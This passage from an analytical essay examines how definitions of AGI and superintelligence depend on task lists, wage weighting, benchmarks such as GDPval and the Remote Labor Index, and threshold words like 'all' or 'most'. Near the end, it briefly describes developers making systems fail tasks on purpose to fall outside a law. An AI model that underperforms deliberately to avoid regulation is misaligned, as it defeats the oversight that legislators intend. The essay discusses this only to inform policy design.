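Almost everything people do takes some thought, so "cognitive" must mean more than "involving thought" to exclude anything. On a narrow reading, a cognitive task is one that a person could do from start to finish at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) takes roughly this view of AGI, limiting the term to "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He says that this leaves out dealing with the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

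A broader reading includes any task that is hard mainly because of the thinking it requires, even if it also requires manual work. Another reading divides every task and counts only the mental part. Five kinds of skilled work show how much these readings differ.

| Task | Possible wholly at a computer? | Hard mainly because of the thinking? | The mental part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | no | arguable, since dexterity matters too | deciding whether and where to cut |
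| Teaching a child to read | only in remote lessons | yes | working out what the child has misunderstood |
| Persuading a jury | not in an ordinary courtroom | yes | choosing the arguments and the words |
| Leading a team | in part | yes | setting goals, dividing the work, judging people |
| Running a laboratory | in part | yes | choosing experiments and interpreting them |

Laboratory directors often leave the bench work to others, so an AI that chose the experiments and told technicians what to do would be running the laboratory in much the same sense. But if an AI may rely on physical help in a laboratory, it is hard to say why it may not do so in an operating theatre, where it could steer a robotic arm or instruct a junior surgeon. If such help is allowed, nearly every physical job contains a cognitive task, and the list becomes much longer than Mollick's. Otherwise, the AI falls short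 of human surgeons because it has no body, however good its judgement is.

Persuading a jury requires only words, and an AI might do it better than any barrister in a mock trial. Real courts, however, generally hear only the parties themselves or their licensed lawyers. Surgeons and schoolteachers usually need licences too. Whether an AI outperforms humans at these tasks depends on whether superintelligence is defined by what a system could do if the law allowed it, or by what it can do under current law. Under the second definition, a legislature could keep any system below the threshold by reserving enough tasks for people, without any change to the system.

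Customers' preferences also make it hard to decide which tasks should count. Some parents would want a human teacher even if their child learned to read just as quickly from a program. If they are paying for a human being's company, no machine can supply it, and under a definition that requires "all" tasks, one such service would keep every machine below the threshold. It seems sensible to leave these services out, but it isn't always clear which they are. A patient who insists on a human surgeon may want human contact, or may be wrong about who is safer. Leading a team is even harder to classify, because getting people to follow is a large part of the skill. If a team ignores good instructions because they come from a machine, observers will disagree about whether the team is prejudiced or the machine can't lead.

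### What makes work economically valuable

Paid work seems easier to identify than cognitive work because wages are recorded. But the share of paid work that an AI does better than people can depend on whether we count occupations, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours, with 40 in offices earning $50 an hour and 60 in care and construction earning $20 an hour. An AI that outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the rest would outperform them at 40% of paid work measured by hours, but 62.5% measured by wages.

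| What the definition counts | The AI's share |
| --- | --- |
| Occupations, if the official list has three for offices and five for care and construction | 3 of 8, or 38% |
| Hours | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Wages | $2,000 of $3,200 an hour, or 63% |
| Wages, plus unpaid care at $20 an hour | $2,000 of $4,100 an hour, or 49% |

The last row assumes that people also do as much unpaid care as 45 full-time workers would. The AI does "most" of the work only if the definition counts wages and ignores unpaid care. National accounts leave out most unpaid care and housework. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, although the housework stays the same. A definition based on wages or on gross domestic product (GDP) would count a nanny's work but not a parent's. In ordinary English, unpaid work can be "valuable", so the Charter's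 wording could be read to include or exclude it.

The AI's share of the work also depends on the country. In a poorer economy with ten office workers earning $5 an hour and ninety farm workers earning $1, the same AI does 36% of the work, measured by wages. If the two economies are pooled in dollars, its share is 61%, close to the rich country's figure, because the poor country's wages add little to the total. Measured by hours, it does 25% of the pooled work. OpenAI's Charter mentions benefiting all of humanity but doesn't specify whose economy its definition of AGI refers to.

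### How many tasks a job contains

Any count of tasks depends on where one task stops and the next begins. Suppose a list has ten jobs, each entered as a single task, and an AI can do six of them, or 60%. If one of those jobs is instead entered as twenty tasks, the list has 29 entries. The same AI's share rises to 25 of 29, or 86%, if it can do every part of that job, and falls to 6 of 29, or 21%, if it can do no part of it.

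Weighting by wages solves part of the problem. If each job is weighted by its wages, and the twenty tasks share their job's weight equally, splitting the job no longer makes it count for more. But splitting can still give the AI partial credit for a job it can't do as a whole. Suppose the ten jobs pay equally and the AI can do 18 of the 20 tasks in such a job. It gets no credit for the job when it is listed as one entry and nine-tenths of the credit when it is split, which raises the AI's total from 60% to 69%. The higher figure is fair if a person can easily do the other two tasks, but misleading if the 18 are worthless without them.

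The research organisation Epoch AI met this difficulty when it tested AI systems on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) marked the systems against a detailed rubric, and the two leading models averaged 65%. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Evidently, a system can satisfy most of the items on a rubric and still not do the job adequately.

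An older survey suggests that experts also think differently about tasks and jobs. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other researchers the same question about every occupation. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the first group gave even odds of this happening by 2047, and the second by 2116.

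Those answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast for full automation of occupations should therefore be no later than 2047, the forecast for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of something short and self-contained, while "occupation" reminded them of the work that connects a job's separate tasks. Respondents were told in both questions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted onto a jury, so legal barriers shouldn't explain the gap. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap shows how much a forecast of "human-level" AI can depend on whether the question refers to tasks or occupations.

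### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two research teams have tried to build a test out of paid work. At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and used a language model to classify each one as digital or not.

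This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. American wages total more than $10 trillion, so even a perfect score would cover only about a third of the country's paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own past work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

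OpenAI used wages to help choose the occupations, but its main results use five tasks from each one. Every occupation therefore counts equally in the score, regardless of how many people work in it or how much they earn.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the market for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI bought samples of finished work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added a few projects from elsewhere. The resulting 240 projects had taken people an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI passes if a majority think that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the AI passes.

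The Remote Labor Index also reports the dollar value of the projects each system completes, which can rank systems differently than the share of projects completed (the automation rate). In the first round, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects. At the prices the freelancers had charged, Sonnet's completed projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858, out of a possible $143,991. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so a system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money.

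Scores on both tests have risen quickly. The best system in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

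### Why the two tests disagree

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 did well on one of the two tests and poorly on the other. Brand and Burnham report that it matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives it 2.5% at a medium setting. Someone using OpenAI's Charter definition could have cited the first figure to argue that AGI was close, or the second to argue that it was far off.

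Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. Brand and Burnham found that GDPval consists largely of research and writing, with answers that are mostly text or office documents. One task, for example, is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment. Remote Labor Index projects more often involve multimedia, such as making a 3D model of earbuds with five animations or arranging a song for particular instruments. This is partly because the evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web viewer, which ruled out work such as back-end programming. AI systems in early 2026 were much better at producing text than at checking whether an animation looked right.

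Length is a less convincing explanation. Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and Brand and Burnham thought this was part of the reason for the low scores. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the AI systems did no worse on the long ones. The systems still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some work that takes people hours, such as coding.

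The test conditions also differed. According to Brand and Burnham, each system had one hour and little useful software in the first Remote Labor Index runs. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second AI to criticise the work. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects fairer testing rather than better models, although nobody has measured how much.

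Both tests leave out many kinds of work. GDPval excludes manual work, communication between people, work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, and anything that uses proprietary software. Its instructions also supply all the context, which an employee would often have to find out, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that the systems did worse when given less of it. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, tutoring, teamwork such as project management, and anything whose results take time to appear. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Scoring 100% on both tests would not show whether an AI could operate on a patient, teach a child, address a jury, lead a team or run a laboratory.

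A bigger sample doesn't solve this if the same kinds of work are missing. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. But the researchers chose text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. The results are good evidence of how AI is improving at such tasks, but they can't show what share of all work those tasks make up.

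### When success lowers the price

Defining superintelligence with tasks weighted by wages or prices creates another problem, because AI changes the prices. Suppose the wage bill for all paid work is 100, and an AI can do work worth 60 of it. If competition between AI suppliers then cuts the price of that work by 90% and nothing else changes, the AI can still do the same tasks, but their share of the total value falls from 60% to about 13% (6 out of 46).

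| | At the old prices | At the new prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work the AI can do | 60 | 6 |
| Work it cannot do | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |
| The AI's share | 60% | 13% |

At the old prices the AI does most of the economically valuable work, and at the new prices it does 13% of it. It has lost no ability. It stops qualifying because it succeeded so well that the work became cheap. In general, if an AI can do a share s of the work at the old prices, and the price of that work falls to a fraction p of what it was, its new share is:

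sp ÷ (sp + 1 − s)

After a 90% price cut, p is 0.1, and the AI's share of the total stays above half only if s was initially above 91%. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann's "Economic Turing Test" has the same weakness. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and AI becomes "transformative" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. If the weights are based on what those jobs pay after AI has entered the market, AI could reach that threshold and later fall below it.

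A 90% price cut is plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, and a tenfold fall is a 90% cut. The price of the finished work would probably fall more slowly, because someone still has to commission and check it.

The calculation also assumes that people buy the same amount of work as before. If they bought ten times as much of the AI's work at a tenth of the price, spending on it would stay at 60 and its share wouldn't change. If they bought three times as much, spending would be 18 and the share 31%. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks. If pay for those tasks rose by a fifth, with the amount of work unchanged, the AI's share would fall from 13% to 11%.

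The obvious remedy is to fix prices at some date. The Remote Labor Index does this by valuing every project at what the freelancer originally charged. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of a fixed set of projects falls when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. In the example above, the cost falls from 100 to 46, so autoflation is 54%. Such a measure rises when AI makes work cheaper, whereas the AI's share at current prices falls.

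Fixed prices and fixed lists of tasks both go out of date, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as the use of AI grew, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. A list from 2025 will gradually include more work that nobody pays for. But a list that is regularly revised to match what people are paid to do will omit whatever machines have taken over, just as it would now omit calculating by hand, which was once an occupation. AI might never outperform humans at most of the work on such a list, because tasks would be removed once AI was good enough at them.

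### A measure that covers every task

Shane Legg, whose "minimal AGI" compares machines with typical people, had earlier worked out a measure of intelligence with Marcus Hutter that involves no people, jobs or prices. The Legg–Hutter measure, from 2007, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a world for the agent to act in and a rule for rewarding it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

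This removes most of the problems with lists of tasks. A robot's arms are part of the environment, so nobody has to decide whether surgery is cognitive. Licences and wages have no special role. Splitting a job into parts doesn't change the result, because the sum already includes the whole job and each part as separate environments, with weights that the formula fixes.

But nobody can calculate the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single weight can be impossible to establish. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, others never stop, and no general method can tell which are which. Researchers can approximate the highest-scoring agent possible, but Genewein and colleagues say that these approximations are still impractical, and that the brute-force versions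 need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each further gain.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, a difference theorists often ignore. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a task's weight could change by a factor of up to 2^100, about a million trillion trillion. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

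Even if a computer could calculate the sum, the measure would be poorly suited to a law on superintelligence. It gives each agent a score, but nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Its weighting also differs from most people's priorities. Describing an operating theatre and a living patient takes an enormous number of bits, so surgery would have almost no weight compared with very simple puzzles. Genewein and colleagues, who use the measure only as a rough guide, mention that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but someone would then have to decide which tasks those are.

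## How many tasks: all, essentially all, most or a broad range

Suppose a legislature has decided which humans to compare AI with and has published a list of 1,000 equally weighted tasks. It must still specify how many of the tasks a system has to perform better than those humans to count as superintelligent. Current definitions use four kinds of threshold: "all", "essentially all", "most" and "a broad range".

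### The four phrases, read strictly

| Required share | A system that just passes | A system that just fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All" | wins 1,000 tasks | wins 999 |
| "Essentially all" | no fixed point, but 995 with five trivial losses should pass | no fixed point, but 900 should probably fail |
| "Most" | wins 501 | wins 500 |
| "A broad range" | wins 300, spread over many kinds of work | wins 300, all of them in programming |

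A system that fails to outperform humans at even one cognitive task doesn't meet a definition that says "all". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. If he is right, Astra doesn't meet that definition. Testing errors make it even harder to show that a system does. If each test gives the wrong result 1% of the time, a system that is better than people at all 1,000 tasks tested has about one chance in 23,000 of a perfect record (0.99 to the power of 1,000).

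How demanding "all" is also depends on how many tasks are on the list. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester reported in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra met all three of its criteria for AGI (learning by itself, collaborating and building tools), though it barely met two of them. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks instead. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so meeting all of Forrester's criteria is probably easier than succeeding at most of the ten tasks.

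"Essentially all" allows exceptions but leaves open how many, and whether their number or their importance matters. Suppose one system loses to humans at 60 unimportant tasks, and another loses at only two, learning from experience and making plans. The second system is closer to "all" if we count the exceptions, but the first is closer if we weigh them by importance. "Virtually all" and "nearly all" have the same problem. So does Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's phrase "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists among the popular definitions of AGI. A real borderline case is ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels. This falls short of "all" and easily satisfies "most", but people could reasonably disagree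 about whether it satisfies "essentially all".

"Most" means more than half of whatever the definition counts, whether that is tasks, hours or wages. An AI that beats humans at 501 of 1,000 tasks and loses at the other 499 would therefore meet a definition that requires it to beat them at most tasks. This might surprise some readers, because in conversation people often use "most" to mean well over half.

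"A broad range" refers to the variety of tasks and sets no share, so it isn't just a weaker version of "most". If 600 of the 1,000 tasks were in programming, a system that outperformed humans only on those would do so on most of the tasks without covering a broad range. "Many" doesn't set a share either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on "many" cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found support only under the family based on task performance.

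### Why uneven ability makes the wording decisive

Real AI systems compare better with humans at some tasks than at others, so a system could surpass humans at "most" tasks long before it surpasses them at "all" tasks. If its lead or lag were the same at every task, it would reach both thresholds at the same time.

*A Definition of AGI* links this unevenness to training data, since language models are strong in the subjects that have the most of it, such as general knowledge and mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the opposite is true for people. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, which included walking but not chess.

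A system's performance can vary even within what looks like a single skill. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When testers described the same patterns in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people.

A simple model shows how much time can pass between thresholds. Suppose a system's lead over humans varies across tasks along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and its average lead grows by one unit a year. The system outperforms humans on half of the tasks when its average lead is zero, on 95% after another 1.64σ years, and on 99.9% 3.09σ years after the halfway point.

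| Spread of ability (σ) | Time from half of the tasks to 95% | Time from half to 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (nearly even) | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2 (very uneven) | 3.3 years | 6.2 years |

With the larger spread, a law with a threshold of "most" tasks would take effect more than three years before one with a threshold of "95%", and more than six years before one that allowed only one loss in 1,000. Real gaps don't all close at the same speed, though, and some could take much longer.

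### Counting wins, averaging scores, or taking the lowest

Definitions that say "most" or "essentially all" count wins, but researchers who try to measure general intelligence more often average the scores, and some look at the lowest one. Let a(t) be the system's score on task t, on a scale where the human baseline scores 100 and a match counts as a win. With the weights w(t) and the required share q from the general pattern, the three rules are:

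- share of tasks won: Σ w(t) × [a(t) ≥ 100] ≥ q
- weighted average: Σ w(t) × a(t) ≥ 100
- lowest score: min a(t) ≥ 100

Here are three invented systems, scored in ten equally weighted domains.

| Domain | Forgetful system | Maths specialist | Narrow winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 180 | 20 | 101 |
| Reading and writing | 140 | 20 | 101 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 1,000 | 101 |
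| Reasoning | 130 | 20 | 101 |
| Working memory | 120 | 20 | 101 |
| Storing new memories | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Retrieving memories | 110 | 20 | 101 |
| Vision | 105 | 20 | 20 |
| Hearing | 105 | 20 | 20 |
| Speed | 190 | 20 | 20 |
| **Share won** | **90%** | **10%** | **60%** |
| **Average** | **129** | **118** | **69** |
| **Lowest** | **10** | **20** | **20** |

If the threshold is "most", the forgetful system passes when we count its wins and when we average its scores, but its lowest score is far below human level because it can hardly learn anything new. The maths specialist passes only when we average, because one enormous lead makes up for nine bad results. The narrow winner passes only when we count wins, because the count doesn't reflect how badly it does in the other four domains.

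Capping every score at 100 stops the maths specialist from passing, since its average falls to 28. The forgetful system still averages 91. A capped average can reach 100 only if every domain does, so at that threshold it is the same as the lowest-score rule. Any lower threshold T leaves room for a gap. With n equally weighted domains, the weakest could be as low as:

100 − n × (100 − T)

If a system's score is its average across ten domains, with 100 as human level, it could reach a threshold of 95 with one domain at half of human level, or a threshold of 90 with one at zero.

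### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released in October 2025, uses a capped average across ten domains. Each domain contributes at most 10%, and a score of 100% means that the system matches a well-educated adult in all ten. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. The paper specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed exam, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may reach different totals.

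| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

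GPT-5 got full marks in only two of the ten domains, or 20%, although its overall score of 57% made it look more than halfway to AGI. Its lowest score was zero, for storing new memories, which it would need to do to recall today what a user said yesterday.

A system's total score also depends on how much weight each ability gets. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that bases half of the score on sensory and motor ability. A program that had no body but was perfect at everything else would score 50% on that measure, but it could score 100% on the one proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors, who leave out movement and touch. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

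They don't seem to have scored any later models. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published table. The scores are out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Astra did something close to this in ARC Prize's games. The ability to store memories may have improved less, since Forrester says that what Astra learned in those games "dies with the run".

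In 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. His threshold is lower than the 100% that defines AGI, and a system could reach 95% with half marks for memory storage.

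### Gaps that an average hides

Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves raise the main objection to a total score, that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Burnell and colleagues don't combine their ten faculties into a total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory can still get nine points for speed.

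Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging treats abilities as interchangeable, when in fact they depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, so a failure in one place limits the rest. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages in which a number p sets how far strengths may make up for weaknesses:

M(p) = ((1/n) × Σ s(i)^p)^(1/p)

Here s(i) is the score in domain i. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. As p falls without limit, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's combined measure is the average of M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1.

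| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7 | 24 |

(The 58 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and his co-authors now give.)

The 16 is rather arbitrary. One of GPT-5's scores was zero, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. Using a number a hundred times smaller would lower the result from 16 to 10, even though GPT-5's abilities would be the same. Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests don't measure the same thing.

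The objection itself is sound, though. Fourati also considers a case in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0 to 30. The ordinary average would gain only three points, while the geometric mean would jump to about 55. Three points surely understates the improvement in a system that has begun to remember things.

Fourati doesn't recommend going as far as using only the lowest domain score, which changes only when the weakest domain improves. That score also depends on how finely the testers divide the domains. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning, but that includes full marks for deduction and none for adaptation. With adaptation as a separate domain, the lowest score would be zero even if GPT-5 had a perfect memory. Taking the lowest score across thousands of tasks amounts to requiring "all".

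One reply is that people have gaps too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that we see AI as uneven, and ourselves as even, because we set the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary programs beat him easily. Hassabis and Elon Musk answer that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that we don't notice our blind spots.

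The ten-domain score partly supports them. According to the paper that introduced it, 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a university degree implies, so presumably many well-educated adults would fall short. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single severe gap rules out general intelligence, but such gaps can still be harmful. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ but needed care for the rest of his life. Even a million copies of one model would also all have the same gap, so they couldn't cover for one another as colleagues with different gaps can.

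### Dangerous systems that escape and harmless tools that don't

A ban on systems that outperform humans at "all" tasks could miss very dangerous systems. *A Definition of AGI* lists several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that can create a pandemic virus and another that can run complicated cyberattacks on power grids. Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, the ban wouldn't cover Astra, or a successor that was much better at hacking but still failed at something a child can do.

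Developers could also make their systems fail tasks on purpose. Under "all", a company could exempt its system by training it to write bad limericks, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. If the law required 95% of the 1,000 tasks, a company whose system outperformed humans at all of them would have to make it fail 51, and under "most" it would have to make it fail 500. Sanders and Casar's summary partly addresses this by also covering systems that someone could easily modify to qualify. That would include a system whose developer had switched off an ability, but not one that had never had the ability.

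A law that covers systems able to outperform humans at "a broad range" of tasks could cover too much. For example, a translation program that handles 100 languages can translate each of them into 99 others, which makes 9,900 tasks, and the median adult can do hardly any of them. Its makers would say that translation is a single domain, but the summary refers to "a broad range of domains or tasks", and 9,900 tasks could count as a broad range. The law would not cover chess programs, because one game is not a broad range. Requiring "most" tasks instead would also exclude the translation program, provided the list of tasks was reasonably varied.

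There may be no required share of tasks that includes the dangerous systems and excludes the harmless ones. Suppose a list has ten tasks, and two of them are designing viruses and breaking into computers. One system outperforms humans only at those two, and another only at the other eight, which are all harmless. A required share of 20% or less includes both systems. A share above 20% and up to 80% includes only the harmless one, and a higher share includes neither. Weighting the tasks could fix this example, but only if someone decided beforehand which tasks were dangerous.

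Listing exceptions would partly solve the problem with "all". A law could require a system to outperform humans at all cognitive tasks except writing limericks, judging smells and counting the letters in words. A system would then no longer be exempt because it wrote bad limericks, and nobody would have to argue about what "essentially" means. But the drafters would need to foresee every trivial failure, and AI systems fail in ways that people don't expect. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models did much worse, though a person would hardly have noticed the difference. A drafter would be unlikely to think of that exception, and a developer who wanted to avoid the law could always point to a failure that wasn't on the list.

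Marcus and Brundage's eight-out-of-ten threshold needs no such foresight because it allows any two failures, but these can include important ones. The alternative is to list the abilities that bring a system under the law, rather than those it may lack. If the listed abilities are the dangerous ones, a developer can avoid the law only by removing them, which is presumably what the legislature wanted. The six "precursor" traits in Sanders and Casar's bill work this way, and they apply however badly a system does at everything else.

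## What counts as outperforming, and whether cost and speed are included

A definition that requires a system to outperform people at some share of tasks, such as "all" or "most", depends on what counts as outperforming them at a single task. Both people and AI systems do better work on some attempts than on others. One could compare their average scores, how often they succeed, their best results, or whose work judges prefer.

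Suppose a person and two AI systems each write ten programs for planning deliveries. A client scores every program out of 100 and accepts those that score at least 60. Judges also compare each system's programs with the person's in pairs and choose the higher-scoring program in each pair.

| | Person | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 70 every time | 100 four times, 55 six times | 75 eight times, 20 twice |
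| Average | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| Success rate | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Best result | 70 | 100 | 75 |
| Judges prefer it to the person's work | | 40% | 80% |

Both systems outperform the person if we compare best results, and neither does if we compare success rates. System A has a higher average than the person, but the judges usually prefer the person's work. They usually prefer System B's work to the person's even though its average is lower. This is because they record only which program is better, not by how much, so each of System B's two disasters counts as a single loss.

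The best measure of performance depends on what the work is for. A mathematician's best result matters most because one correct proof is enough and failed attempts can be thrown away, but this isn't true of a surgeon, whose failures can't be. Comparing best results is also unfair unless both sides get the same number of attempts, since the best result tends to improve with more tries.

If superiority is decided by judges' preferences, it is also unclear how to count ties. GDPval's headline figure, for example, includes ties as well as wins, so a system that tied with the professionals on every task would score 100% without outperforming any of them.

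These measures give different results for real systems too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, mostly uses software tasks that a computer can mark. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the performance of AI agents drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead. Hong notes that two of the models that did not meet Epoch's standard for employees are at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

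### "Significantly" and the ceiling problem

The Future of Life Institute's petition describes AI that could "significantly" outperform all humans. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it can be tiny. A system that succeeds in 91% of 10,000 attempts is significantly better in this sense than a person who succeeds in 90% of the same number. A system that succeeds in seven out of ten attempts is not significantly better than a person who succeeds in five out of ten, although the observed gap is much larger. In the petition, the word presumably refers to a large difference, but no figure is given.

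Any figure would also need a scale. Raising a success rate from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point, but it halves the number of failures. The same change is a small gain for someone writing advertisements and a large one for someone checking aircraft parts.

Chess has a scale on which "far surpass" makes sense. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

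1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best human players, which implies an expected score of 99% against them. In noughts and crosses, however, an adult who has learned the game can always force a draw, so no machine can beat that adult, however intelligent it is.

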